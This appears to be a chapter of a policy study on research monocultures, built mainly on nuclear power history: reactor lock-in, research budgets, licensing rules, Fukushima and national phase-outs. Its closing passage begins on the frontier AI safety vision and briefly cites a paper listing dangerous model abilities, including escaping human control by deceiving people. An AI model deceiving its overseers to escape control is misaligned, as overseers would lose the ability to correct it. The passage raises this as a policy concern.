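A research or policy field is a monoculture when funding, rules and expertise all favour one approach, so that alternatives lack the means to develop. A dominant vision does not by itself make a field a monoculture, though critics sometimes assume it does. Under Jasanoff's definition of a sociotechnical imaginary, people can share a vision, build institutions around it and perform it in public while money still reaches others who want something different. Showing that a field is a monoculture therefore requires evidence about those others and what they were able to do.

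Jasanoff and Kim expected visions to have rivals. Hendriks and colleagues quote Jasanoff's opening chapter in *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, which states that several imaginaries can "coexist within a society in tension or in a productive dialectical relationship". Jasanoff adds in the same chapter that legislatures, courts and the media often elevate one imagined future above the others for policy purposes. The Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard also points out that members of the public form their own picture of the people in power and use it to hold them responsible. So a dominant vision normally coexists with others. It is far from a monoculture when a minority tradition still has a laboratory, a small budget and a few supporters in parliament, as it may.

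Researchers know less about how some visions stay dominant. Hendriks and colleagues found many studies that document belief in technological progress but few that explain why it lasts. One exception, by Levidow and Raman, describes institutional routines in which officials looked to technology and markets for answers, pushing public accountability aside. Another, by Longhurst and Chilvers, found community groups that kept alternative visions going under similar pressure.

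### From vision to monoculture

A shared vision could produce a monoculture through a series of ordinary decisions:

1. Officials who hold the vision define the problem in its terms. If the future is abundant nuclear electricity, the problem is how to build reactors, and using less electricity is somebody else's subject.
2. They put money into solving the problem as they have defined it.
3. The money pays for laboratories and university courses, which train one kind of expert.
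4. Those experts advise the regulator, and the measurements they know best end up in the rules.
5. When somebody proposes an alternative, reviewers turn it down as unproven. It is unproven largely because nobody paid to test it.

The last decision sends the next round of money back to the favoured approach. Nobody has to act in bad faith, and a reviewer who rejects an untested design may be making a sensible choice. The sequence can also break at any point, for example if a cautious funder pays for a second option, or if a regulator writes a rule about results and leaves the method open.

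The licensing of the reactors at Midland, Michigan, shows the first step toward a monoculture. The licensing board thought it was not its job to ask whether people needed the electricity. The choice between reactor designs shows what can happen next.

### How ordinary water won

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors. They use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. Ordinary water also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched uranium, which is expensive to make. Other designs could run on natural uranium. British and French reactors used carbon dioxide gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. Canadian reactors used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs far fewer neutrons.

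Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to *Pressuring light water*, an article in the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International. Britain opened a gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956, a year before the first full-scale American plant started up. The article, drawing on a study by the economist Robin Cowan, attributes the eventual choice of light-water reactors mainly to factors outside the technology.

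Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used the case to test a theory about technologies with dynamic increasing returns, meaning that they get cheaper or better as more people adopt them. When two such technologies compete, an early lead tends to grow, and the market may settle on the one that would have been worse in the long run. Economists call this lock-in. The early choice persists because past investment and learning make switching costly.

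Light water's early lead came from the US Navy, which wanted a reactor compact enough for a submarine. Captain Hyman Rickover's programme chose pressurised water. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission assigned the same group to build a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and they adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier. By the time a civilian market appeared, American companies had years of experience with light water. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but the sales persuaded other utilities that the technology was ready. According to Cowan, light water had become entrenched before its rivals were ready to compete.

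Cowan's account is persuasive about light water's head start but less persuasive about how much worse it was than the alternatives. Cowan reports that light water "is considered inferior", and an article from South Korea, *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, goes further, arguing that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. But few of the alternatives ever ran in large numbers, so these comparisons are between a mature technology with known faults and designs whose faults engineers had yet to find. The one rival that had a rich sponsor for decades, Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor, did poorly. Britain built 14, several of them very late and over budget, and never sold one abroad. This does not prove light water was best, but it does show that at least one alternative failed to win customers despite a fair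 amount of funding.

### A head start in numbers

In a hypothetical example of this mechanism, the first reactor of design A costs 100 and the first of design B costs 90. For both designs, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost per reactor by 20 per cent.

| Unit | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 90 |
| 2nd | 80 | 72 |
| 4th | 64 | 57.6 |
| 8th | 51.2 | 46.1 |

B is cheaper in every row. But suppose the military orders eight of A, for reasons unrelated to electricity, and nobody orders any of B. A utility that now wants one reactor can pay about 51 for A or 90 for B. It buys A, which makes A even cheaper for the next customer.

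B could still catch up, since its sixth unit would cost about 50.6, slightly less than A's eighth. But someone would have to buy the first five units of B for a total of about 336, while five units of A at 51.2 each would cost 256. Most of the benefit from spending the extra 80 would go to later buyers, so no single utility has a good reason to spend it. A government might, but only if it believed that B's costs would fall as A's had, and it could not know that without building some units.

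Lock-in is hard to blame on anyone because every buyer in the example chooses correctly, and the outcome is still worse than it could have been.

### When experience makes reactors dearer

The example depends on costs falling with experience, but real nuclear costs have often risen. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the US Congressional Budget Office compared 75 American reactors. Adjusted for inflation, costs rose from roughly $1,300 per kilowatt of capacity for reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 to about $4,800 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. On average, the 75 reactors cost about three times their owners' estimates.

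France built standard designs for one national utility and its costs still rose, so muddled management cannot fully explain the rise in American costs. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Arnulf Grubler, 2010) estimated that the real cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first and last reactors of the French light-water programme. Figures that the French state auditors published two years later imply that it came closer to doubling. South Korea is the main exception. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs there fell by about half over several decades, although other researchers have questioned the data.

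Rising costs seriously weaken the simple version of lock-in. If each doubling had *raised* costs by 20 per cent, the eighth unit of A would cost 172.8, and any buyer would switch to B at 90. Defenders of the theory can reply that experience did save money, but that larger plants and stricter safety rules added more than it saved. That may be true, but utilities still had to pay the total cost.

Part of Cowan's argument still holds because the rush of orders between 1966 and 1968 came before buyers knew what the reactors would cost. Reactors took many years to build, so utilities relied on forecasts. American manufacturers did not disclose the true costs of their fixed-price plants, and there was little data on large reactors of any kind. Buyers probably stayed with light water because they expected costs to fall, and because experience did provide trained operators, fuel suppliers, and a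 regulator who knew what to ask. A familiar design with rising costs can still look like a safer choice for a buyer than an unfamiliar one whose costs nobody knows.

In the early 1970s, several American utilities chose a different design and ordered large gas-cooled reactors from General Atomic. The company lost all the orders within a few years, as demand for new power stations of every kind collapsed. Most of the disappointed customers left nuclear power altogether, which lock-in to one reactor design cannot explain.

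### Where the research money went

While reactors competed with one another, nuclear power also competed with other kinds of energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, tracks government budgets for energy research, development and demonstration. According to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* (2023), nuclear power's share of its members' total fell from 75 per cent in 1974 to 20 per cent in 2022. As late as 1990, energy efficiency and renewable energy each received only 7 per cent, but by 2010 each received 22 per cent.

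The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) describes a fall from 60 to 20 per cent since the 1970s. Its starting figure is probably lower because it groups the budgets by decade, beginning with 1975 to 1984. The report adds that the decline has stopped.

Nuclear power's falling share of energy research budgets understates its decline, because those budgets also shrank relative to the economy. IEA members spent about 0.1 per cent of their combined economic output on energy research in 1980 and now spend less than 0.05 per cent. Combined with nuclear power's share of the budget, these figures imply that nuclear research took roughly 0.06 per cent of output around 1980 and takes less than 0.01 per cent today.

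Nuclear power's three-quarters share of public energy research is the best evidence in the nuclear record of a monoculture in funding, but that evidence has limits. Reactors cost far more to study than insulation does, so an even-handed government might still have spent more on them. The data begin in 1974, after the important choices had been made, and the totals for nuclear power do not separate light water reactors from other designs. They also don't show whether officials turned down good proposals for solar power or received very few. There was no nuclear monoculture in electricity generation, since coal, oil and gas supplied far more of the world's power throughout.

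The later figures are also evidence that a monoculture need not last. After the oil crises, governments wanted energy from more sources, and over the following decades they moved the money. The shift was slow, and sixteen years after the series began, efficiency and renewables together received only 14 per cent of it.

### Experts, rules and a reactor that ran out of sponsors

American nuclear engineering grew up under wartime and then Cold War secrecy, and the people who forecast its costs mostly came from inside the industry. Kuhn's 1966 study of the industry's workforce described how its firms recruited and organised their staff. Kuhn was broadly sympathetic to the industry and wrote before its financial troubles. Later critics read the study as describing firms that reproduced the same narrow outlook in each new group of employees, and they linked this to the bad forecasts that followed.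 The link is plausible, but the critics already knew that the forecasts had failed, which made it easier to see.

The rules offer firmer evidence, because anyone can read them. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted its General Design Criteria, which set minimum requirements for "water-cooled" plants similar to those it had already approved. A few years later it added a rule on emergency cooling that limited the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The limit makes sense for a light-water reactor, because hotter tubes may break up, but a reactor with liquid fuel has no such tubes, so the limit can't be used to judge its safety. Its designers would have had to persuade officials to accept a different safety test before they could show that their reactor passed it.

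The rules made other designs harder to license but did not forbid them. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed a gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain, Colorado, in 1973, but the plant had a poor operating record. In 2018, 47 years after the criteria were adopted, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published guidance on adapting them to reactors that do not use ordinary water.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small experimental liquid-fuelled reactor, with its fuel dissolved in molten salt, from 1965 to 1969, and proposed a larger one. The Atomic Energy Commission had meanwhile put most of its hopes for an advanced reactor into the fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses. In 1972 the commission published an evaluation that listed the technical problems still facing the molten-salt design, and it cancelled the programme the following year. H. G. MacPherson, one of the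 programme's leaders, wrote in 1985 that only Oak Ridge really understood the technology, while work on the fast breeder was going on in many parts of the country. Officials, he explained, could not justify moving large sums from the breeder to the molten-salt reactor.

MacPherson's account closely matches this sequence. Molten salt had few experts because it had little money, and the shortage of experts was part of the reason it got so little. The account comes from someone whose project lost, however, and the problems in the 1972 evaluation, including corrosion, were real. Nobody knows whether another ten years of funding would have solved them. The fast breeder did receive that funding and never became a commercial success in the United States, so the commission's confidence in it was no better founded than Oak Ridge's hopes for molten salt.

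### What Japan did not plan for

A monoculture can also form around an assumption. Before 2011, Japanese nuclear companies and officials generally assumed that a severe accident would not happen in their country. The IAEA later called this assumption a major factor in the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi, where a tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors. People in the industry thought an accident on that scale "simply unthinkable", plant operators accepted the idea, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. When the accident came, workers had to improvise in conditions nobody had trained them for, often without the right equipment.

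Japanese regulators wrote the assumption into their rules. In 1990 the Nuclear Safety Commission issued a guideline telling designers that they need not plan for a long loss of electrical power, because it expected the power lines or the backup supply to be repaired. In 1992 it left it to the companies to decide whether to take precautions against severe accidents. At Fukushima the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and the switching equipment, and several reactors went without normal power for days.

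Once a guideline says that an event need not be planned for, companies have little reason to study it, hold drills for it or buy equipment. Each year without such an event then seems to confirm the guideline. The same cycle left untested reactor designs unproven, although here the neglected alternative was a precaution.

In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, far higher than the plant was designed to withstand. Managers asked for more study and did not build new defences in time. The belief in safety may have made the warning easier to put aside, though it did not prevent the company from producing it.

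An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament held 900 hours of hearings on the Fukushima nuclear accident. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission found that the relationship between the regulator and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that the company had come to control the agency meant to supervise it. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) traced the root causes to organisations and regulations that supported bad reasons for decisions, more than to the competence of any individual.

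Capture and shared belief are different explanations, because a captured regulator may know of a danger and say nothing, while one that sincerely believes the plant is safe sees nothing to report. TEPCO's own reform task force described a mixture of the two in October 2012. It said the company had feared that new precautions would suggest the existing plants were unsafe and so strengthen opponents and lawsuits. Because the company had promised local people complete safety, it could not easily ask them to practise for an accident.

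Japan's research budget was also unusually concentrated on nuclear power. Modern Power Systems, citing IEA data that run to 2024, reports that the nuclear share fell from 69 per cent to 36 per cent in twenty years, which puts the higher figure several years before the accident. This concentration is consistent with a commitment to one technology, but it is weak evidence about accident planning, which depends on what the nuclear researchers were asked to study. American utilities ran reactors of the same basic types but prepared more for a long loss of power, so the hardware did not dictate the assumption.

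### What the shared vision explains

The United States chose light-water reactors mostly because of its navy. Military demand had given American engineers much practice with the design, and military enrichment plants provided a ready supply of the fuel it needed. Britain and France at first lacked enrichment plants on that scale, and they wanted plutonium for weapons, which gas-cooled reactors could make. A shared vision of peaceful atomic power does little to explain why one country preferred water and another gas.

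The ambition to demonstrate a peaceful use of atomic energy helps to explain why a submarine reactor became a power station so quickly. The United States had plenty of coal in 1953 and no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials wanted a demonstration soon, which favoured the design closest to ready. Without that ambition, the navy might have kept its reactors at sea for another decade, while other designs had time to mature.

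France gives the clearest evidence that a national vision can survive a change of technology. In *Political Designs*, Gabrielle Hecht follows two early French reactors, one built by the atomic energy commission with plutonium in mind and the other by the nationalised electricity company. Hecht argues that in designing them, engineers and managers were also shaping French politics. Both reactors used gas and graphite, and many French people saw the design as a national achievement. But in 1969 the government abandoned it for light-water reactors built under American licence, largely because the electricity company thought they would be cheaper. The vision of a great nuclear France survived and soon came to include the new reactors.

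The comparison in *Containing the Atom* supports the same conclusion. American and South Korean officials held different visions but relied mainly on the same technology, although South Korea also bought four heavy-water reactors from Canada. A technical monoculture can therefore develop without a single vision, and a technology can be replaced even when the vision behind it is strong.

Industry influence accounts for much of the rest. Westinghouse and General Electric sold reactors below cost to win the market, and American export loans helped spread them. Japanese utilities had a financial stake in the belief that their plants were safe. Sunk costs also matter, but they are easy to confuse with lock-in. The locked-in buyer in the worked example makes no mistake in choosing A, because A is cheaper now. A buyer who stays with A because of money already spent, even when B would be cheaper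 from now on, is making the sunk-cost mistake.

A shared vision seems to contribute most at the start, when officials decide which problem deserves a large budget, and later, when people decide which doubts are reasonable. In between, contracts and trained staff can keep an approach going even among people who no longer believe in it.

### Signs to look for in any field

Researchers can look for a monoculture without knowing what caused it. The history of nuclear energy policy suggests several signs of a monoculture and, for each sign, some findings that would be evidence against one.

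- **Money.** One approach takes most of the funding for many years, and newcomers with a different one cannot get even a first grant. Researchers should check absolute sums as well as shares, because an approach can lose share while its budget grows. They should also ask what the work costs, since a cheap line of research may need only a small share.
- **People.** The experts who judge proposals trained in the same few places and have worked for the organisations they assess. A field where respected critics hold secure posts, and sometimes win the argument, is in better health.
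- **Rules.** Regulations name a measurement that only one approach can produce, like the temperature of a fuel tube. A rule that limits the dose of radiation reaching the public leaves more room, because any design can try to meet it.
- **Standards of proof.** Reviewers reject an alternative for lack of data while excusing the same lack in the favoured option. American utilities ordered light-water reactors far larger than any in operation, at a time when the cost data were poor. If reviewers hold both options to one standard and the alternative fails, its supporters have simply lost.
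- **Warnings.** People inside the field produce evidence against a central assumption and nothing follows from it. The test is whether a warning leads to an experiment, a drill or a change of plan within a reasonable time.
- **Spare capacity.** If the main approach failed next year, nobody would have the staff or equipment to start on another. Funders can keep a second option alive quite cheaply, and a small working laboratory is stronger evidence against a monoculture than a paragraph about diversity in a strategy document.

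A single sign of monoculture is weak evidence, because most young fields have few experts and a good idea may deserve most of the money for a time. The evidence is much stronger when the signs appear together and last, and stronger still if they remain after the favoured approach has begun to disappoint. A researcher also has to name the alternatives in advance, because almost any field can look like a monoculture to someone whose proposal was rejected.

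Finding a monoculture would not show whether one approach had crowded out another. An alternative may lack funding because a rival took money it would otherwise have received, which is crowding out, or because nobody would have funded it anyway.

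## When nuclear visions were resisted or replaced

If a dominant vision deprives its rivals of money and expertise, those rivals should be weak when it fails. Several countries have refused nuclear power, abandoned it or returned to it, so we can examine what happened to the alternatives there. These countries are a biased sample, however, because they exclude places where the dominant vision never weakened.

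### Buan

In July 2003 the head of Buan county, a farming and fishing district in south-western South Korea, applied to host a national repository for nuclear waste on the island of Wido, although the county council had voted against it. Many islanders were in favour, partly because they expected compensation, but mainland residents held candlelit protests for months and kept their children out of school. The government sent in thousands of police. In February 2004 residents ran their own referendum, which the government did not recognise. About 72 per cent of voters took part, and 92 per cent of them rejected the repository. The government then gave up on the site.

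*A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* compares how nuclear experts, environmental activists, and residents on both sides of the dispute talked about these events. It finds that policymakers had kept residents out of decisions on nuclear policy, and that the residents' own ideas of a good society never spread to the rest of the country. Those ideas met part of Jasanoff's definition of an imaginary, since people in Buan held them collectively and expressed them in public, but the ideas lacked institutional support.

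According to the study, residents who opposed the repository still need recognition and compensation for what happened to them, and neglecting this leaves a hidden source of conflict around nuclear sites. Some also wanted a different energy future. In the village of Deungyong, former protesters began installing solar panels in 2005, hoping to produce much of their own energy. The project remained local, and the national plan kept adding reactors.

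The government did change how it chose sites. In 2005 it took spent fuel out of the repository project, offered the host 300 billion won and required a local vote. Four districts competed, and Gyeongju won with 89.5 per cent in favour. This process was much fairer than the one in Buan, but voters could only accept or refuse a facility and had no say in how much waste the country should produce. The Buan study describes South Korea's participatory schemes as "partial" inclusiveness. The protesters had stopped a project and improved the way sites were chosen, but had not weakened the national commitment to nuclear power.

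### How Austria came to define itself by refusal

*Embracing the "atomic future" in post-World War II Austria* describes how, from the end of the war to the 1970s, Austrians built pro-nuclear institutions and made the "atomic age" part of a new, progressive picture of the nation. The country completed a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and in November 1978 the government held a referendum on whether to switch it on. Opponents won with 50.5 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Some of them were probably voting against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had staked his reputation on the plant. Parliament banned nuclear power stations a few weeks later.

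A result that close could hardly express a national identity. Ulrike Felt, an STS scholar at the University of Vienna, has studied how Austrians came to have one. In her account, people first assemble a fragile imaginary from whatever is at hand. In Austria this included the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, a proud history in nuclear physics, worries about waste and health, and suspicion of a foreign atomic lobby. People then repeat and rework the imaginary in different settings until it becomes stable.

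Supporters of Zwentendorf kept trying to open it until the mid-1980s, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 ended their hopes. The first ban had taken only weeks, but broad agreement among Austrians to reject nuclear power took most of a decade. Florian Bayer, who summarises Felt's argument in a master's thesis, writes that Austrians have since used every occasion, including Fukushima, to restate their position and so keep it in memory. In 1999 parliament put the nuclear ban into constitutional law.

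An imaginary built on refusing a technology can displace other views, just as one built on adopting it can. *Embracing the "atomic future"* argues that the anti-nuclear identity erased the memory of the earlier optimism. Bayer, writing on a University of Vienna blog, complains that the same identity has fed nationalist and xenophobic reactions to reactors in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

### Germany, France and Japan after Fukushima

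Every nuclear country faced the Fukushima accident in March 2011, much as the United States and South Korea had both faced Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, German leaders concluded that even a technically advanced country could not rule out a disaster. Months earlier, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years, overturning a phase-out that Social Democrats and Greens had made law in 2002. Within days of the accident, she suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors off the grid. A commission of reactor experts found German plants fairly robust, but Merkel also appointed an ethics commission that included clergy and sociologists, and it advised leaving nuclear power within a decade. Parliament approved the phase-out in June by a very large majority. Politics helps explain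 the hurry, since the Greens made large gains in a state election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the accident. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, only a few months late, despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

In France, officials mostly saw the Fukushima accident as an engineering problem. The safety authority told the state-owned operator to add a "hardened core" of emergency equipment that would survive extreme floods and earthquakes. The accident also opened a political debate, and François Hollande won the presidency in 2012 after promising to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from about 75 to 50 per cent by 2025. Parliament put this target into law in 2015. A later government postponed the date to 2035, and in 2023 parliament dropped the target. Over those years France closed only two reactors, both at Fessenheim.

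Japan's reactors shut down one after another for inspection and stayed shut. None ran between September 2013 and August 2015. A new regulator wrote much stricter rules, and in September 2012 the government proposed giving up nuclear power in the 2030s. That government lost an election in December, and by 2014 its successor again called nuclear power an important source of electricity. But only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024, because safety reviews, lawsuits and reluctant local governments held up the rest.

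Dependence on nuclear power explains part of the pattern. Replacing three-quarters of a country's electricity is much harder than replacing the roughly 22 per cent that German reactors supplied in 2010. But Japan relied on its reactors only a little more than Germany did and chose differently. Japan had little domestic fuel and could not import electricity from neighbours, while Germany had coal, a connected grid and a phase-out law it had only just overturned. The accident mattered in all three countries, but each government's response depended heavily on its existing energy supplies, grid connections and laws.

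### South Korea's phase-out and return

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power. An earthquake the year before had increased fears among people living near reactors. His government suspended construction of two reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, which were 29.5 per cent complete and had cost 1,600 billion won ($1.4 billion), according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. Moon let a citizens' panel decide whether to finish them.

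The organisers surveyed 20,006 people by telephone and invited 500 to take part. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation, panel members received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter from each side and met for three days in October. NucNet's *construction set to resume as south korea commission votes in favour* (2017) reports that 59.5 per cent of the 471 who completed the process wanted to finish the reactors. Yet 53.2 per cent also supported reducing nuclear power in general, so at least 12.7 per cent of the panel, or about 60 people, must have wanted both to complete the two half-paid-for reactors and to reduce nuclear power overall.

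The majority for reducing nuclear power exceeded half by slightly less than the survey's margin of error, which was 3.6 percentage points according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. The main reason people gave for finishing the reactors was a stable power supply. In a paper for the Korean Nuclear Society, Kim Cheol-min argues that the closing presentation by the side that wanted to cancel swayed the final survey through recency bias, the tendency to give most weight to what we heard last. The society's members have an interest in the matter, but the point about the order of speakers is reasonable.

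Moon accepted the result and asked his supporters to do the same. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) welcomed the experiment but criticised the short time for deliberation and the lack of consideration for people living around the plant, a complaint that people in Buan would have recognised.

South Korea's phase-out changed plans for new reactors far more than it changed the power supply. Moon's government closed two old reactors and cancelled several planned ones, including two at Yeongdeok on the east coast. Reactors already under construction went ahead, and nuclear power supplied about 27 per cent of the country's electricity in both 2017 and 2021. Yoon Suk Yeol won the presidency in 2022 on a promise to reverse the policy, and revived two of the cancelled reactors.

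Lee Jae-myung, who belongs to Moon's party, became president in June 2025 but did not revive the phase-out. In January 2026 his government confirmed plans for two more large reactors and a small one. World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026) reports that four local governments applied to host them, and that the operator chose Yeongdeok for the two large reactors. The selection committee called a stable power supply "essential for securing national competitiveness and for future generations", which echoes Park Chung Hee's vision. In October the regulator approved ten more years of operation for two reactors whose design lives had expired, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea's Kori 3 and 4 set for restarts in 2027* (2026).

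### American radiation rules under review

In the United States, the change came from Congress and the president. Congress asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024 to ensure that its work did not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders that went much further. In one, he complained that the commission had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without properly considering the drawbacks of such caution. The order also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and required the commission to reconsider how it regulates low doses of radiation.

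American radiation rules limit the doses that workers and the public may receive. They also require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already under the limit. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) traces ALARA to the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size. The model is hard to check at low doses because researchers cannot easily tell which cancers radiation caused.

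In July 2026 the commission proposed to keep the dose limits but drop ALARA, which it had applied for 50 years. Under the new "graded approach", facilities would have to take stricter precautions as doses came closer to the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) quotes the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying "We're just removing the ambiguity". Nieh expected little change at existing large plants but thought companies designing small reactors could move faster. Critics worry that doses will rise towards the limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy had already stopped using ALARA, and that in late August the commission was still preparing to do the same.

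The commission has moved faster on licensing. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor planned for Wyoming. The review took about 18 months, much less than originally scheduled.

These changes weaken the American vision of containment but do not replace it. The government is trying to regulate less strictly, but reactors still need licences and the dose limits remain. The government is also keeping its role as insurer, and in 2024 Congress extended the cap on accident liability until 2065.

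### Data centres as a reason to build

Trump's administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity, and McDermott links the goal to surging demand for electricity from data centres and artificial intelligence. The clearest effect so far has been on old reactors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, local residents fought the restart of the undamaged reactor up to the Supreme Court. That reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In September 2024 its owner announced that it would reopen the plant and sell the electricity to Microsoft for 20 years. The reopening required a customer willing to pay, but it didn't require anyone to change their view of the accident.

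In South Korea the effect on planning has been large. In June 2026 Lee's government announced three "megaprojects" in computer chips, AI data centres and robotics. By July senior officials were already talking about building more reactors than Yoon had planned, according to Lee Jae-young's *Government Goes Beyond Reversing the Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). In August official planners forecast that by 2040 chip factories and other advanced industries would need more than 24 gigawatts and data centres another 11.9. *Nuclear Deliberation Breaks Down* (2026), an article in the weekly news magazine Hankyoreh 21, notes that the first figure was about six times the one published in April and the second about three times, and that together they equal the output of 26 large reactors.

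New reactors would probably arrive too late to meet this demand. Hankyoreh 21 calculated that six recent South Korean reactors had taken, or would take, an average of at least 16 years and 9 months from their first appearance in a national plan to completion. Even on the government's estimate of 13 years and 11 months, a reactor started in January 2027 would not be ready until December 2040. Shin Kori 5 and 6, which the citizens' panel voted in 2017 to finish, are still under construction and should open in 2027 and 2028.

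The forecasts are also uncertain. Jeong (2026), in *The Lee Jae-myung Government's Electricity Plan*, quotes critics who complain that the forecasts depend on information from the companies that want the power. In October the climate and energy minister hinted that he might cut the forecast for data-centre power demand (Song 2026, *Climate Minister Hints at Lower Data-Centre Power Forecast*).

Lee's government has set up a second citizens' deliberation, which asks 300 people to choose a range for nuclear power's share of electricity, but it has gone badly. Environmental groups refused to nominate experts because they believed the process would only justify expansion. On 23 November the three experts who favoured more reactors suspended their participation because they wanted the panel to discuss 2050 as well as 2040. Two days later, a briefing by neutral experts replaced a public debate,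 and Ok (2026) reports in *Nuclear Deliberation Shaken by Conflict* that many of the 100 seats were empty. The members began receiving a 208-page sourcebook about two weeks before their main meeting, set for 11 to 13 December. The 2017 panel had about the same amount of time to read 70 pages.

Some of the strongest objections come from people who live under the power lines. A group from Miryang and Cheongdo, quoted by Jeong, accuses the government of exploiting rural regions to supply power to chip factories near the capital. Their dispute is now over pylons, but as in Buan, it is about who bears the burden of the country's development.

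### What came before each change

| Change | Shortly before it | What institutions did |
|---|---|---|
| Austria refuses, 1978 | Organised opposition and a referendum | Ban within weeks; constitutional law in 1999 |
| Germany leaves, 2011 | Accident and a state election | Oldest reactors shut at once; the last in 2023 |
| France sets a lower target, 2012 to 2015 | Accident and a presidential election | Two reactors closed; target dropped in 2023 |
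| Japan stops, then returns | Accident, then a change of government | New regulator; 14 reactors restarted by the end of 2024 |
| South Korea plans a phase-out, 2017 | Earthquake and an election | Two reactors closed; nuclear share about the same |
| South Korea returns, 2022 to 2026 | An election, then new demand | Cancelled reactors revived; new sites chosen |
| United States loosens rules, 2025 to 2026 | An election and new demand | Radiation rule proposed after 14 months |

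An accident alone did not decide any of these cases. Chernobyl confirmed a decision that Austrians had already made, and Fukushima had opposite results in Germany and France. Elections come up most often, but partly because almost any democratic government that changes its energy policy has won one. A change of regime doesn't reliably explain the outcome either. *Containing the Atom* shows that South Korea's commitment to nuclear power survived the end of military rule, whereas *Carnation Atoms*, a history of nuclear energy in Portugal, describes massive anti-nuclear demonstrations after the 1974 revolution, and Portugal never built a nuclear power station.

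Opponents did best where they had a way to turn popular support into a decision. Austrians had a binding vote, and German Greens had seats in parliament. People in Buan had to organise their own referendum, which could stop a repository but could not change national policy.

Speeches and targets usually changed within months, while reactors took years or decades to follow, partly because power stations are expensive and last a long time. Japan is a partial exception, because its reactors stopped almost at once and official support for nuclear power recovered while most of them were still idle.

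### What happened to the alternatives

German opponents of nuclear power had been preparing a replacement for more than thirty years. In 1977 campaigners against a planned reactor at Wyhl founded the Öko-Institut, a research institute in Freiburg. Its 1980 study of how the country could manage without nuclear power or oil popularised the word *Energiewende* (energy transition). From 1991 a law guaranteed payments to producers of renewable electricity, and by 2010 renewables supplied about 17 per cent of the country's power. When Merkel changed course, her officials had studies, companies and a working subsidy scheme to build on.

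All this happened while Germany was still running a large nuclear industry, so a dominant vision does not necessarily shut out alternatives. The alternatives survived because some of their support came from outside the nuclear establishment, including an independent institute, a political party and eventually a law that provided financial support.

South Korea's experience fits the claim better. Nam (2026), in *Gov't rush on new nuclear power plants for chip cluster unrealistic*, reports that the government turned to reactors because demand was growing faster than renewable capacity. Decades of favoring nuclear power probably contributed to the shortage of renewables, which now makes more reactors look necessary. Scarce land and an isolated grid also contributed, and nobody has worked out how much each factor mattered.

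The cases therefore support a weaker version of the claim. South Koreans kept imagining and campaigning for other futures, and in 2017 a citizens' panel supported two reactors while favouring fewer overall. But a government that suddenly needed another option could use only what someone had already paid to develop.

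## Whether the frontier safety vision is a sociotechnical imaginary

A vision can deprive other visions of money and expertise only after institutions have adopted it, and it is not obvious that they have adopted any vision of AI safety. The most likely candidate is the frontier safety vision, the view that AI safety chiefly means preventing catastrophes caused by misuse of frontier AI or loss of human control over it. Its supporters include company founders, academics, officials and street protesters, who agree much more about the danger than about how to address it.

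### What its supporters believe

In July 2023, 24 researchers from AI companies, think tanks and universities published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposed rules for the most capable models. It gave four examples of abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need such rules. The model might help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, or escape human control by deceiving people. The first three are mainly dangers of misuse.

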